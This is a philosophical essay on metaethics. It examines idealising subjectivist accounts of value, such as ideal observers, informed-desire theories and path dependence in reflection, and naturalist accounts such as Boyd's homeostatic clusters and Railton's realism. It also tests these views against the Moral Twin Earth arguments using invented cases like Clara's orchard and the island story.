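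Yudkowsky's answer depends on the overlap he expects among the values of most human beings, though in *The Meaning of Right* he gives up hope of finding arguments that would persuade every possible mind. If he is right about the overlap, only aliens would have a different standard, such as the creatures in one of his fables who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The slaveholder would share our standard but misunderstand what it implies, and the abolitionist who tells him that slavery is wrong would be correct by that shared standard.

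If he is wrong about the overlap and we do not all respond alike, there is no single thing for "value" to refer to, and we seem left with values-for-me and values-for-you. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, identifies this as a recurring problem for theories that define value by our responses. People's present values plainly differ, so we can answer the slaveholder's speech only if those differences would disappear once people knew the facts and had thought them through.

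## Values after reflection as the standard

Many subjectivists expect such differences to shrink as people learn more, so they take as the standard what people would value after reflection. For a single person, this *idealising subjectivism* comes to the following:

> X is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would value X after undergoing a certain idealisation.

The idealisation might consist of learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly, removing contradictions among the person's values, or reflecting for a very long time. Theorists choose different idealisations, and much of the trouble with the view comes from that choice.

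The words "and because" make the view subjectivist. Without them, a naturalist could accept the definition. A naturalist might hold that cruelty is wrong because of the pain it causes, and that anyone who fully understood pain would come to hate cruelty. Fully informed people would then disapprove of cruelty, but their disapproval would not make it wrong.

Naturalists can treat the result of careful reflection as *evidential*, meaning that it indicates what is right, as a photograph of the finish shows who won a sprint without making them the winner. Idealising subjectivists treat the result as *constitutive*, meaning that it makes the moral claim true, as judges' marks make someone the winner in figure skating. So two people could agree about everything Mary would value after reflection and still disagree about whether she had discovered what is right or made it so.

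### Whose reflection counts

The definition covers what is valuable for one person. To extend it to morality, a subjectivist has to say whose idealised attitudes determine what is right and wrong.

John Stuart Mill gave an early model of this standard in his competent judges, who know two ways of living well enough to compare them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes the root idea that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option is better for her, whatever else is true of it. Mill's judges helped inspire many later theories on which a person's good depends on her informed preferences.

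Roderick Firth applied the idea to morality in 1952. On his account, an act is right if an imaginary *ideal observer* would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine each one vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no passion for or against anyone involved, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Mary and Ruth face the same standard, because the same observer judges them both. But "otherwise normal" leaves room for differences of temperament, so two observers who fit the description might react differently to the same act.

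Richard Brandt tested an actual person's desires by imagining her better informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy". On this view, Ruth's selfishness is irrational if she would lose it after picturing other people's lives often enough, whether or not she would welcome the change.

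Peter Railton noticed that what a fully informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide for someone who knows less. A traveller lost in Naples needs a map, but she would have no use for one if she knew every street. Railton therefore made the informed self an adviser, so that a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. He offered this as an account of a person's good, and he defended a kind of naturalism about moral rightness. He thought that a person's good must be able to engage her, at least if she were rational and aware, and he called any other conception "intolerably alienated".

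In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that moral claims presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If they would, Ruth is wrong by a standard that is also her own. Sobel doubts that they would. He points out that nobody expects people who make ugly things to be contradicting themselves, and that immorality likewise looks mean and selfish but not incoherent. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects to the comparison with colour perception that some philosophers use to support such views, because an object's colour produces a perception in us, whereas a responsible person appreciates moral reasons by taking many considerations into account.

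Sharon Street expects no such convergence. On her constructivism, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true for that person if it follows from their other values and the non-moral facts. Street accepts that a person could coherently value very strange things without being mistaken. Examples include John Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass and Derek Parfit's man who, even after ideal deliberation, has no wish to avoid future agony. Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics". She argues that if we imagine them in enough detail to be sure they are coherent, they turn out to be so unlike us that we should be less confident that they are mistaken.

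| Version | Whose attitudes count | Could Ruth's selfishness be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | An impartial observer's | Yes, if the observer would disapprove of it |
| Brandt | Her own, after vivid exposure to the facts | Only if the exposure would remove it |
| Railton, on a person's good | Her own fully informed self's, as adviser | Only if her adviser would want her to want something else |
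| Smith | Those of all fully rational people | Yes, if they would all reject it |
| Street | Her own, made coherent | Only if it conflicts with something else she values |

The versions that can imply that Ruth is mistaken, whatever she is like, require an assumption. Firth assumes that the judge is impartial, and Smith assumes an agreement that may not exist.

### Mistakes that idealisation explains

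On all these accounts, people can be wrong about what is valuable because their present attitudes can differ from their idealised ones. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes someone who wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. The desire disappears, and the change looks like progress. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also go wrong by failing to want something, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

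A missing fact alone can't explain other mistakes. Suppose Paul has campaigned for years against a neighbour's factory and believes that he cares about the river. If he saw how much he envies the neighbour, he would lose interest in the campaign. Or suppose Petra prefers the flat by the park to the flat by the station, the station flat to the one by the river, and the river flat to the one by the park. If she will pay £50 each time to move to a flat she prefers, after three moves she will have paid £150 and be back in her original flat.

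In the courtroom case, as in the case of the glass of petrol and tonic, learning the fact doesn't change the person's ultimate aims. But no fact about the flats determines which of her three preferences Petra should drop, and learning about his envy doesn't settle whether Paul should stop caring about the river or go on caring for a better reason. In these two cases, the idealisation has to specify which of the person's attitudes survive.

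This matters because much of the appeal of idealising comes from cases like the courtroom. People usually have conflicting aims, half-formed principles and habits of judgement that they trust more on some days than on others. An idealising subjectivist needs a procedure that turns these into a definite set of values without first knowing what the right set is. If people instead had a fixed list of ultimate aims, a subjectivist could read their values off the list, and idealisation would only have to find the best means to those aims.

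### Clara's orchard

Sobel holds that such a procedure must meet two demands. First, it must be procedural, meaning that it can't simply require people to desire whatever is most worthy of desire, since that would bring in the independent standard that subjectivists reject. Second, it should bring out the person's own concerns. A theory that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays would meet the first demand, because it would favour no particular object of desire, but it would be arbitrary.

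Full information is the obvious condition to place on reflection, and it seems not to need the person's prior approval. If there are no independent moral facts, someone who knows all the other facts has nothing left to learn that could correct her values. But this knowledge may not constrain her values enough.

Suppose that Clara has inherited an orchard from her father and promised him, before he died, that she would never sell it. She believes three things and has never compared them:

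1. Things go better or worse for a person only through what he feels.
2. Selling the orchard would wrong her father.
3. Nobody can wrong a person without making things go worse for him.

She also knows that the dead feel nothing. One friend argues that because her father cannot feel the sale, it cannot make things go worse for him and therefore cannot wrong him, so Clara should give up her second belief. Another friend argues that because of the promise, the sale would wrong her father and therefore make things go worse for him, even though he would never feel it, so Clara should give up her first belief.

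Clara's rule is to accept any valid argument whose premises she believes when she hears it.

| Clara hears first | What she gives up | Why the other argument then fails | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument from feeling | That selling would wrong her father | It needs the belief she has given up | She cares only how people feel, sells the orchard and gives the money to a hospice |
| The argument from the promise | That only feelings make things better or worse for people | It needs the belief she has given up | She cares about keeping faith with people who will never know, and keeps the orchard |

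Each argument removes a premise that the other needs, so Clara's final values depend on which friend speaks first. Hearing the arguments again wouldn't change them, because the argument she heard second would still rely on a premise she no longer believes. In either order, she knows the same facts, has heard the same arguments and has followed her rule correctly. This is *path dependence*, in which the end point of reflection varies with the order in which facts, arguments or experiences arrive. With ten such pairs of arguments, each independent of the others, she could end with any of 1,024 sets of values.

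She might do better to hear both friends together. She would then see that her three beliefs can't all be true, but she couldn't tell from logic alone which to drop. She could even keep the first two and decide that a person can be wronged without being worse off. Under a different rule, she would drop whichever belief she held least firmly. The order in which she heard her friends would then not matter, as long as it didn't affect her confidence. But somebody has to choose that rule, and it isn't obviously a good one, because people often hold most firmly what their parents repeated most.

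Many philosophers would tell Clara to seek *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Both versions of her have already reached it about the orchard. To choose between them, someone would have to say how much weight a simple principle deserves against a strong conviction about a case. Scientists who prefer simple theories can check whether such theories have predicted well, but an idealising subjectivist has no independent moral results to check against, because on this view the procedure makes the results correct.

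### Letting the person choose the procedure

Perhaps Clara should decide how she reflects. If she trusts firm convictions more than neat principles, her idealised values are the ones she would reach by giving those convictions more weight. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what an AI should aim at, draws partly on the same idea, since it appeals to what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were.

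Clara may have no settled view about how to reflect. She may trust her judgement most when she is calm, but also suspect that she understands her promise best when she is grieving. Her conflict then remains, now between her views about how to reflect. It is also unclear why preferences about reflection should overrule all others. Smith raised a similar objection to Humeans, who think that reasons come from desires. He argued that they have no good ground for favouring a desire about one's desires over a stronger ordinary desire. A man who wants his colleague to fail, and wishes he didn't want it, has two desires. Most of us side with the wish, but perhaps only because we think malice is bad.

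The worst difficulty is that if a person's present attitudes fix how he should reflect, he can't be wrong about how to reflect. Suppose a man grew up in a sect and believes that the only proper way to reflect is to consult its founder's book. His idealised values are then whatever the book recommends, even if the founder wrote it as a joke. He probably wouldn't trust the book if he knew where it came from, but this objection appeals to the procedure he would choose after an idealisation, and his present attitudes were supposed to determine which idealisation to use.

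### Procedures that approve themselves

If we say that the right procedure is the one a person would choose after idealisation, we need to specify which idealisation she goes through before choosing. Answering "the one she would choose after idealisation" is circular. One way out is to accept a procedure that anyone would choose again after going through it.

This test is too easy to pass. There could be two retreats, one that turns every visitor into an ascetic within a week and one that turns every visitor into a pleasure-seeker. Visitors to both would leave convinced that the week had opened their eyes. They would recommend the retreat they attended and condemn the other, because they would think their new way of life was the best one. Both retreats would therefore pass the test. The murder pill would also pass if it left people glad they had taken it.

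The test fails because people judge the procedure by the values they have when it ends, so their approval is weak evidence that it served them as they were when they began. Regret is more informative. If people who finished reflecting wished they had never begun, a newcomer would have some reason to stay away.

Clara could try to avoid this problem by having someone check her reasoning, perhaps a version of herself who is better rested and has more time. But that version could make mistakes too, and any limit on the number of checks looks arbitrary. This regress is harmless for someone who only wants better advice, since she can stop when further checks no longer seem worth the trouble. It is a problem for a theorist who needs to specify the one procedure whose output makes moral claims true. Perhaps the answers would stop changing after enough checks. Even so, the two versions of Clara could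 still disagree after years of checks by her friends, if each check used the beliefs that the first argument had left in place.

### Knowing every life from the inside

Full-information theories also face an objection to the informed self they describe. Around 1995, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel, following David Velleman, argued that nobody could perfectly forecast all the lives open to them.

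Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach was unworkable. One of his examples is a first kiss. To know what each possible first kiss would be like, a person would have to experience many of them, but after one she could no longer learn what another would be like as a first kiss. Similarly, a monk's satisfaction in a life of few pleasures may depend on his not remembering many evenings in Paris in detail. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), Sobel says that the limits the theory removes play a fundamental part in forming our capacity to value things as we do.

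Even if the informed self lived each life in turn and forgot it before the next, she would still have to compare them at the end. If she remembers the monk's life while also remembering Paris, she doesn't remember it as it was for the monk. If she relies on a report of it instead, she loses the vividness that was meant to make her an authority.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices that would make us into different people, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever life we choose, we will come to value some of what it contains, so it is hard to say from which point of view the informed self should compare them. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, reports that Rosati also requires a person's good to connect with what that person cares about. A stranger's preferences don't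 automatically have that connection, and a being who had absorbed every possible human life might be just as much a stranger to Clara.

Rosati doubts that the judgements of an imaginary informed self have authority over us. Murphy compares her objection with a complaint about Rawls's original position, an imagined situation in which people agree on principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Some critics doubt that an agreement between imaginary people can bind real ones. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, so it gives her no proper way to ask what kind of person to be. She may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that the theory can count these ideals among the motives. This still leaves open how much they should weigh against everything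 else the person wants, which was Clara's difficulty.

An adviser may also know things it can't communicate. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want us to want depends on what it could reliably convey to us. If Clara's informed self recommended a wholly unfamiliar way of life that it knew was best for her, but could give her no intelligible ground for wanting it, it would be asking her to want something for no reason she could see.

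These objections count most against requiring a person to have *all* the information. Bernard Williams required only that a person's desires not depend on false beliefs, and Lewis required only accurate imagination. Other subjectivists measure how well each life satisfies the desires within it, so nobody has to hold several lives in mind at once. By 2009, Sobel himself thought informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he did not claim to have answered all the objections he and others had raised.

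### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch objects that subjectivists have no right to idealise. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), he considers someone who looks at his watch to find out the time. It makes sense for him to change the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because there is a correct time and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. If his watch determined the time, these precautions would be pointless, since whatever it showed would be correct. Enoch thinks we have the same kind of reason for wanting people to be informed and clear-headed before they judge what is valuable. We think there is an answer, and that informed people are more likely to get it right. A naturalist can give this reason for idealising, but a subjectivist can't.

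A defender of idealising might answer that it gives more plausible results than relying on actual desires. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that it makes the idealisation ad hoc, since someone could always adjust a theory until its verdicts looked right. A defender might also appeal, as Lewis did, to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether they would value something, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth about value which vivid imagination helps them to find. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value to keep what they can of it. This is a large exception, because several leading subjectivists describe their project in those terms.

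Sobel first replies that if subjectivists had wanted to rig their theory to produce the answers they liked, they would hardly have chosen a standard whose results are so hard to know.

He then gives a reason for idealising that does not rely on independent facts about value. Suppose I want to move to the coast because I imagine it as sunny, but it rains there most of the year. In a sense, I want the place I imagined rather than the actual coast. A desire that would survive an accurate understanding of the coast is more truly a desire for the coast. So a subjectivist who thinks that desires determine what is good for us already has a reason to prefer the informed ones. This idealisation tracks ordinary facts about what the options are like.

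Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the toothpaste she used that morning affects the first taste. They can do this without any idea which flavour she ought to like best.

Sobel also denies that subjectivists should start from actual desires and depart from them only for a special reason. Enoch had argued that subjectivism is attractive because it connects a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel estranged from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse because the desires they would form after hearing the answer were not yet their own. People do, however, disown some of the desires they actually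 have.

Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reason still seems good when applied to accurate beliefs and accurate imagination, but Clara needs more than those. The ice cream testers can treat the effect of toothpaste as a distortion because there is a fact about how each flavour tastes without it. Clara knows exactly what selling or keeping the orchard would be like, but she has no corresponding fact with which to decide whether the argument from feeling or the argument from the promise distorted her judgement.

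Sobel's reason also does not support Firth's impartial judge. Someone with no stake in a dispute over an inheritance does not necessarily know more than the heirs about what the money would mean to them, and may know less. We want the judge to be impartial because we think morality requires impartiality. Sobel restricted his reply to well-being, and Enoch's question remains hard for a subjectivist account of morality.

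### Errors that no reflection would correct

Idealisation explains how Mary can be wrong on Monday, but not how she could still be wrong when her reflection is complete. Andy Egan raised this problem against Blackburn's expressivism in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007).

Expressivists have to explain what people are doing when they say "I think eating meat is permissible, but I might be wrong". Blackburn's explanation is that the speaker worries that some improvement, such as more information or more sympathy, would lead her to give up her view. This works well for ordinary doubts. But when it comes to fundamental moral errors, Egan argues, Blackburn's account treats the speaker differently from everyone else:

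1. A moral view of mine is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to abandon it.
2. A fundamental error is one that no improvement would lead me to abandon.
3. So none of my moral views can be a fundamental error.

If I oppose cruelty and Ruth would approve of it however much she improved by her own standards, I can still say that she is fundamentally wrong, because saying so expresses my own attitude. Egan concludes that on this view I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can.

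In his reply, *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, Blackburn denies that expressivism commits anyone to the claim that her most stable views must be true. He can treat that claim, like "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it", as a moral one, and reject it as an expression of conceit. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, likewise treats smugness as a vice. A person who avoids it brings as much humility to her own side of a moral disagreement as she expects from the other side, so expressivists need not exempt themselves. Michael Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), also defends an expressivist's right to think what the title says.

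If Lenman's humble expressivist is sure that no improvement would change her mind, it is hard to see what she is being humble about. She can admit that she might not know which changes are improvements. That is a real doubt, but it concerns whether her view is stable, and Egan's question was about a stable view.

Idealising subjectivists are in a weaker position than Blackburn because they can't use his reply. He uses stability to explain what people worry about when they doubt their own views, but he can deny that stability makes a view true. A subjectivist who judges each person by that person's own idealised attitudes holds that it does. If Mary's values would survive the right idealisation, her moral claims are true for her, and there is no further mistake for her to worry about. This isn't smug, because Ruth and everyone else get the same immunity from error. Firth can avoid this result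 by having an impartial observer judge Ruth, but he then has to explain how the observer's own settled reactions could be mistaken, and on his theory they couldn't be.

### When idealised selves agree only in part

Clara's two possible selves disagree about selling the orchard, but they may agree about much else. Neither wants to let the trees rot, which would help nobody and would hardly honour her promise. If both rank that option below the other two, a subjectivist can say that letting the trees rot would be a mistake for Clara as she is now, and that she can know this before she decides what, if anything, she owes the dead.

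This suggests a more modest standard, on which one option is better than another for a person if all her idealised selves would prefer it. Where they disagree, the theory doesn't rank the options. The rankings it does give are consistent, because if every self prefers A to B and B to C, every self prefers A to C.

A majority vote would fill the gaps, but it can produce circles like Petra's. Suppose Clara has three idealised selves, and she can sell the orchard, lease it or keep it.

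| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self A | Sell | Lease | Keep |
| Self B | Keep | Sell | Lease |
| Self C | Lease | Keep | Sell |

Two of three selves prefer selling to leasing, two prefer leasing to keeping, and two prefer keeping to selling, so majority voting produces no winner. A different voting rule would produce one, but someone has to choose that rule, and the selves might disagree about the choice too.

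Whether Clara's possible selves agree also depends on which of them we count. If we include the self she would become after a week with the ascetics and the self she would become after taking the murder pill, they will agree about almost nothing. A subjectivist therefore has to exclude some ways of changing Clara's values before checking for agreement. She can do this without a complete theory of good reflection, since hardly anyone thinks that a pill in Clara's tea would show what Clara really values. But an egoist novel that contains no false statements and regularly makes its readers selfish is much harder to classify, and decisions about such borderline cases would affect whether the selves agree.

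If Clara's possible selves disagree, one could conclude that she must choose between their answers, and that her choice makes one of them right for her. Her possible selves are then advisers she can follow or ignore. This view is closer to existentialism than most idealising subjectivists intended, and it raises the question of why she should be bound even when her possible selves all agree. Suppose a reliable forecaster tells Mary that every careful course of reflection would leave her as selfish as Ruth. A strict idealising subjectivist must say that selfishness is already the correct standard for her. Mary could reply that the forecast gives her a good reason to be careful about how she reflects, and many people would agree.

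Partial agreement may be enough to answer the slaveholder's speech. If every careful course of reflection would lead him to condemn slavery, he is wrong by his own standard, even if the courses would leave him with different views about orchards and promises. Whether they would all lead him there is partly a question about his psychology. If even one would leave him approving of slavery, a subjectivist who judges him by his own reflection cannot call him simply mistaken.

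## Natural facts as the standard

A naturalist can call that slaveholder mistaken without asking what he would conclude on reflection, because his conclusion would not change what slavery does to slaves. It is harder to say which natural fact makes slavery wrong, and how the word "wrong" came to refer to that fact rather than another.

In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that "good" could not refer to any natural fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, he imagined someone defining goodness as, say, whatever most promotes human welfare. We could grant that a policy promotes welfare and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas it would be silly to grant that a man is unmarried and then ask whether he is a bachelor. Naturalists often reply that water is H2O, even though people who knew what "water" meant had to discover that. *General Arguments against Ethical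 Naturalism* (Brooks 2019) defends both naturalists who think we discover the link between goodness and a natural property in this way and those who think it follows from what moral words mean.

### Goodness as something like health

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) takes the link to be a discovery and uses health to explain what sort of thing goodness might be. No single measurement settles whether a person is healthy. Sound sleep, a good appetite and physical strength tend to occur together because each helps maintain the others and because processes in the body maintain them all. If someone has only a few of these, there may be no fact about whether she is healthy, however much her doctors know. Boyd calls a property like health a *homeostatic property cluster*.

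His theory of goodness has three steps:

1. Human beings have important needs. Some are physical, and others probably include love and friendship, shared work, control over one's own life, art and recreation.
2. The things that meet these needs support one another when people have them in moderation. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help to keep them together.
3. Goodness is this cluster, along with whatever holds it together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it fosters either.

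Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Comfort, economy and performance conflict at the extremes, but a good design has a fair amount of each, and better engineering can improve all of them at once.

Which needs people have, and what holds the cluster together, are empirical questions. Boyd thinks people have partly answered them through social experiments that nobody planned. For example, nobody could have known what democracy does for people before the first limited democracies existed, and he thinks people could not see how deeply wrong slavery was until after those experiments.

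To explain how "good" came to refer to this cluster, he gives a condition that he applies to scientific words as well. It is rough, and he means it for normal cases:

> A word refers to a kind if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind.

The mechanisms include ways of recognising clear instances of the kind, roughly true beliefs that people pass on, and a habit of deferring to experts. Boyd says that when these mechanisms work, the kind *regulates* the use of the word. Physicists before Einstein were badly wrong about space and time, but they were still talking about mass, because mass regulated enough of what they said about it.

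A community can therefore hold terrible moral views and still be talking about goodness. One critic cites the divine right of kings. In the sixteenth century, the interests of kings and nobles seem to have regulated talk of rights, with human needs playing little part. Boyd agrees about where the doctrine came from, but answers that it would have been useless to the king unless his subjects also spoke of rights in connection with their own real needs. He thinks racist theories of intelligence work the same way. They can help justify keeping a group in bad jobs only because people already know, from other contexts, what intelligence is.

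Boyd acknowledges that he relies on optimistic assumptions about how well human goods fit together. If control over one's own life generally undermined friendship, for example, there might be no cluster for "good" to refer to.

### Interests and unrest

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) proposes a reformed definition of rightness and asks readers to judge it partly by what it can explain. He thinks a realist about anything needs facts that hold whatever we think of them and that also affect us, so that our beliefs have a chance of improving.

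Railton begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would help. Lonnie's fully informed adviser would want him to want the fluids. Railton argues that they are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because of the adviser's preference. The same facts explain why the adviser would recommend them. Railton compares the adviser to a fully informed person who estimates a one-in-five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The physics explains her estimate, but her estimate doesn't affect the uranium. The adviser's preference is likewise only evidence of what is good for Lonnie, so the regress of advisers who check other advisers is a much less serious problem here than it was for idealising subjectivism.

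Lonnie can also learn without an adviser. He buys 7-Up because he recognises the sign, and when he feels better, he buys more. After a few trips like this, he wants clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help. Railton admits that this kind of learning is unreliable and that people can live their whole lives without discovering some of their most basic interests.

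He defines an act or practice as *right* to the extent that it is rational from a social point of view. This means it would be rational to approve of it if everyone affected counted equally and we had full and vivid information about their interests.

Railton argues that facts about what ought to be can help explain what happens. If a roof collapses under snow because its rafters were two inches by six, when they ought to have been at least two by eight, the "ought" belongs in the explanation because it refers to what a roof needs to stay up. Similarly, a society that ignores some group's interests has a potential for unrest, whatever its members believe. Even if everyone in the slaveholding town, including the slaves, thought slavery was just, Railton would still expect alienation and low morale. He thinks these can appear before anybody begins to doubt the system and can help explain why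 people eventually do. If the group becomes able to organise, it puts pressure on the town to adopt norms that take the group's interests into account.

This leads him to expect some norms to improve sooner than others. Nearly everyone can rob or attack nearly everyone else, so prohibitions on theft and violence should come early. Norms against slavery or caste should come late, because the people who gain from these arrangements have little to fear from the people who lose. He thinks history roughly fits, but he calls his account of it sketchy and one-sided. Plantation slavery arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

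The weak point is that pressure depends on power as well as grievance. A well-organised group can win more than its fair share, and children and future generations can't organise at all, though Railton thinks other people come to count these groups' interests among their own. So while unrest is some evidence that a society is ignoring someone's interests, we can't infer much from its absence.

On either theory, the woman who went door to door condemning slavery was already right when 900 of the town's 1,000 people disagreed with her. The town made progress when it changed its mind, and changing back would be a decline. Ruth is wrong to care only about herself, even if no improvement she recognises would change her. A drug that made everyone love slavery but left the slaves' needs as they were would not make slavery right. These verdicts are a large advantage over every form of subjectivism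 that judges people by their own attitudes. But the advantage depends on "right" continuing to refer to the same thing while people's values change.

### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to their liquid and ours to H2O, so if they say "water isn't H2O", they aren't contradicting us.

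Horgan and Timmons devised a moral version of the Twin Earth story as an argument against Boyd, and they defend it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In the version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, producing the most happiness regulates how people on Earth use "good". On Moral Twin Earth, the word is regulated by Kant's test of whether one could will an act as a universal law. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do, and they resent those who ignore it.

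Boyd's condition implies that the two words refer to different properties. Suppose an Earthling says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not be. If each is correct about the property that regulates her own word, both speak truly and they don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong. We take the two to disagree about whether to kill the innocent person, and we don't think that explaining what their words mean would settle the disagreement.

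### The island

The same thing could happen to a single population over time. Suppose human needs have regulated the use of "right" on an island for as long as anyone can trace. Then everyone except a woman named Agnes takes a treatment. Afterwards they feel about obeying the harbour council the way they used to feel about helping people. They are proud when they obey and ashamed when they don't, and they teach their children to feel the same. Their needs haven't changed, so hunger and loneliness hurt as much as before.

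The council forbids anyone to take a boat out after dark. Agnes hears a man drowning and rows out to save him. That night, she writes in her diary that it was right to go. Her neighbours say it was wrong. Three hundred years later, an islander called Vera finds the diary and says so too.

Boyd's condition does not give a date at which the word changed its meaning, because it mentions mechanisms that work over time without saying how much of the past counts. If only the present mechanisms count, "right" began to refer to obedience as soon as the treatment took hold. Agnes and her neighbours, who had shared the word all their lives, would then have been talking past each other by the next morning, which is hard to believe. If the word's history counts too, the change is slower:

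| When the islander speaks | What "right" refers to | "Agnes was right to go" is | If he denies it, does he contradict Agnes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treatment | Meeting human needs | True | Yes, and he is mistaken |
| The morning after | Still meeting human needs | True | Yes, and he is mistaken |
| Some generations later | Partly needs, partly obedience | Neither definitely true nor definitely false | There may be no answer |
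| Three hundred years later | Obeying the council | False | No, he has changed the subject |

Boyd can accept the third row, since he expects words for complicated things to have borderline cases. Place names sometimes change what they refer to in this way. Gareth Evans gives the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island because Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and others followed him. People can use the name without knowing in which year its reference changed.

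The last row is troubling because Vera's verdict on Agnes is true in Vera's language and Agnes's verdict on herself is true in her own, just as with the murder pill. Boyd does better than the subjectivist in one respect. He can say that saving the man was good because of the man's needs, regardless of whether anyone approved. But an islander with Boyd's theory could say just as truly that obeying was right, regardless of whether anyone approved.

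Boyd's point about the divine right of kings doesn't help much, because the council doesn't have to persuade anyone after the treatment. The king did have to persuade his subjects, so he needed them to connect "right" with their own needs.

### Keeping the reference fixed

Janice Dowell argued in 2016 that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are poor evidence. Speakers are good judges of what their own words apply to, because they have learned the conventions of their language. Putnam relied only on that kind of judgement when he asked whether *our* word "water" applies to the liquid on Twin Earth. But judging whether a Twin Earthling's "good" means the same as ours requires translating a language we haven't learned.

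This reply seems strong against the original story, but the island is a harder case for it. Agnes's neighbours learned the word alongside her and are competent in her language, so their sense that they disagree with her is good evidence that they do. If the word's history counts, though, Boyd's view also implies that they disagree, so this isn't evidence against him. Vera is more like the foreigner. About ten generations separate her from Agnes, and each understood its parents and argued with them about what was right. If all those arguments were real disagreements, it is odd that Agnes and Vera should have none. Dowell could answer that small differences in meaning add up, as they do in the history of most old words. They did for "silly", which once meant "blessed", but nobody thinks we disagree with our ancestors about who is silly.

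*Reference magnetism* is a more ambitious reply. David Lewis suggested that some properties, such as mass, mark real divisions in the world, and that words tend to refer to these *elite* properties even when people's use of the words doesn't fit the properties perfectly. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth in 2016. If one moral property is elite enough, people on both planets refer to it, so when they disagree, at least one community is mistaken about it.

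Nobody has a formula for weighing fit against eliteness, but a crude one shows how it would work on the island. Suppose a word refers to whichever candidate has the highest total of fit and eliteness, each scored out of ten. Meeting needs scores five for eliteness, and obeying the council scores one. A generation after the treatment, the islanders' use of "right" fits obedience better, by eight to five, but the word still refers to meeting needs, which has the higher total, by ten to nine. After three hundred years, obedience scores nine for fit and meeting needs scores two, so the word now refers to obeying the council, by ten to seven. In this example, magnetism delays the change of meaning but doesn't prevent it. It would prevent the change only if meeting needs were so elite that no drift in use could outweigh its eliteness.

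It is not obvious why meeting needs is that special. If elite properties are those that explain a lot, obedience might qualify, since it would help historians and sociologists explain much of life on the island. *Moral* importance would be a better basis. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) makes a related proposal. People defer to chemists about what water is, but they don't defer to scientists about what is just, and they revise their views of justice when their moral theories change. So perhaps the *normatively* significant kinds are the ones that regulate moral beliefs and fix what moral words refer to. Agnes and Vera would then be talking about the same thing, provided there is one set of such kinds for both of them. But they disagree about whether needs or orders matter morally, so a realist who gives this reply assumes that one of them is right without showing what makes her right. The realist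 may find that acceptable, since she was asked only how the two could be talking about the same thing.

David Brink holds that moral words refer to whatever properties people need in order to justify characters, actions and institutions to one another. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) objects that this commits him to anti-realism about truth. A simpler problem is that Vera's contemporaries on the island justify themselves by citing orders, and they accept each other's justifications. Brink could say that the orders don't really justify anything, but he would then need an account of real justification that doesn't depend on what people accept.

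Perhaps Agnes and Vera can disagree even if their words refer to different things. Brooks defends this possibility, and also argues that every major theory in metaethics has trouble with Moral Twin Earth. If Vera heard a man drowning after dark, she would stay at home, and she would want Agnes to have stayed at home too. So they seem to disagree about what to do. This removes much of the strangeness of the last row, but it requires the naturalist to borrow from expressivists. The conflict is now between the two women's attitudes, and the moral facts don't settle it, because each woman is right about the facts her own word refers to.

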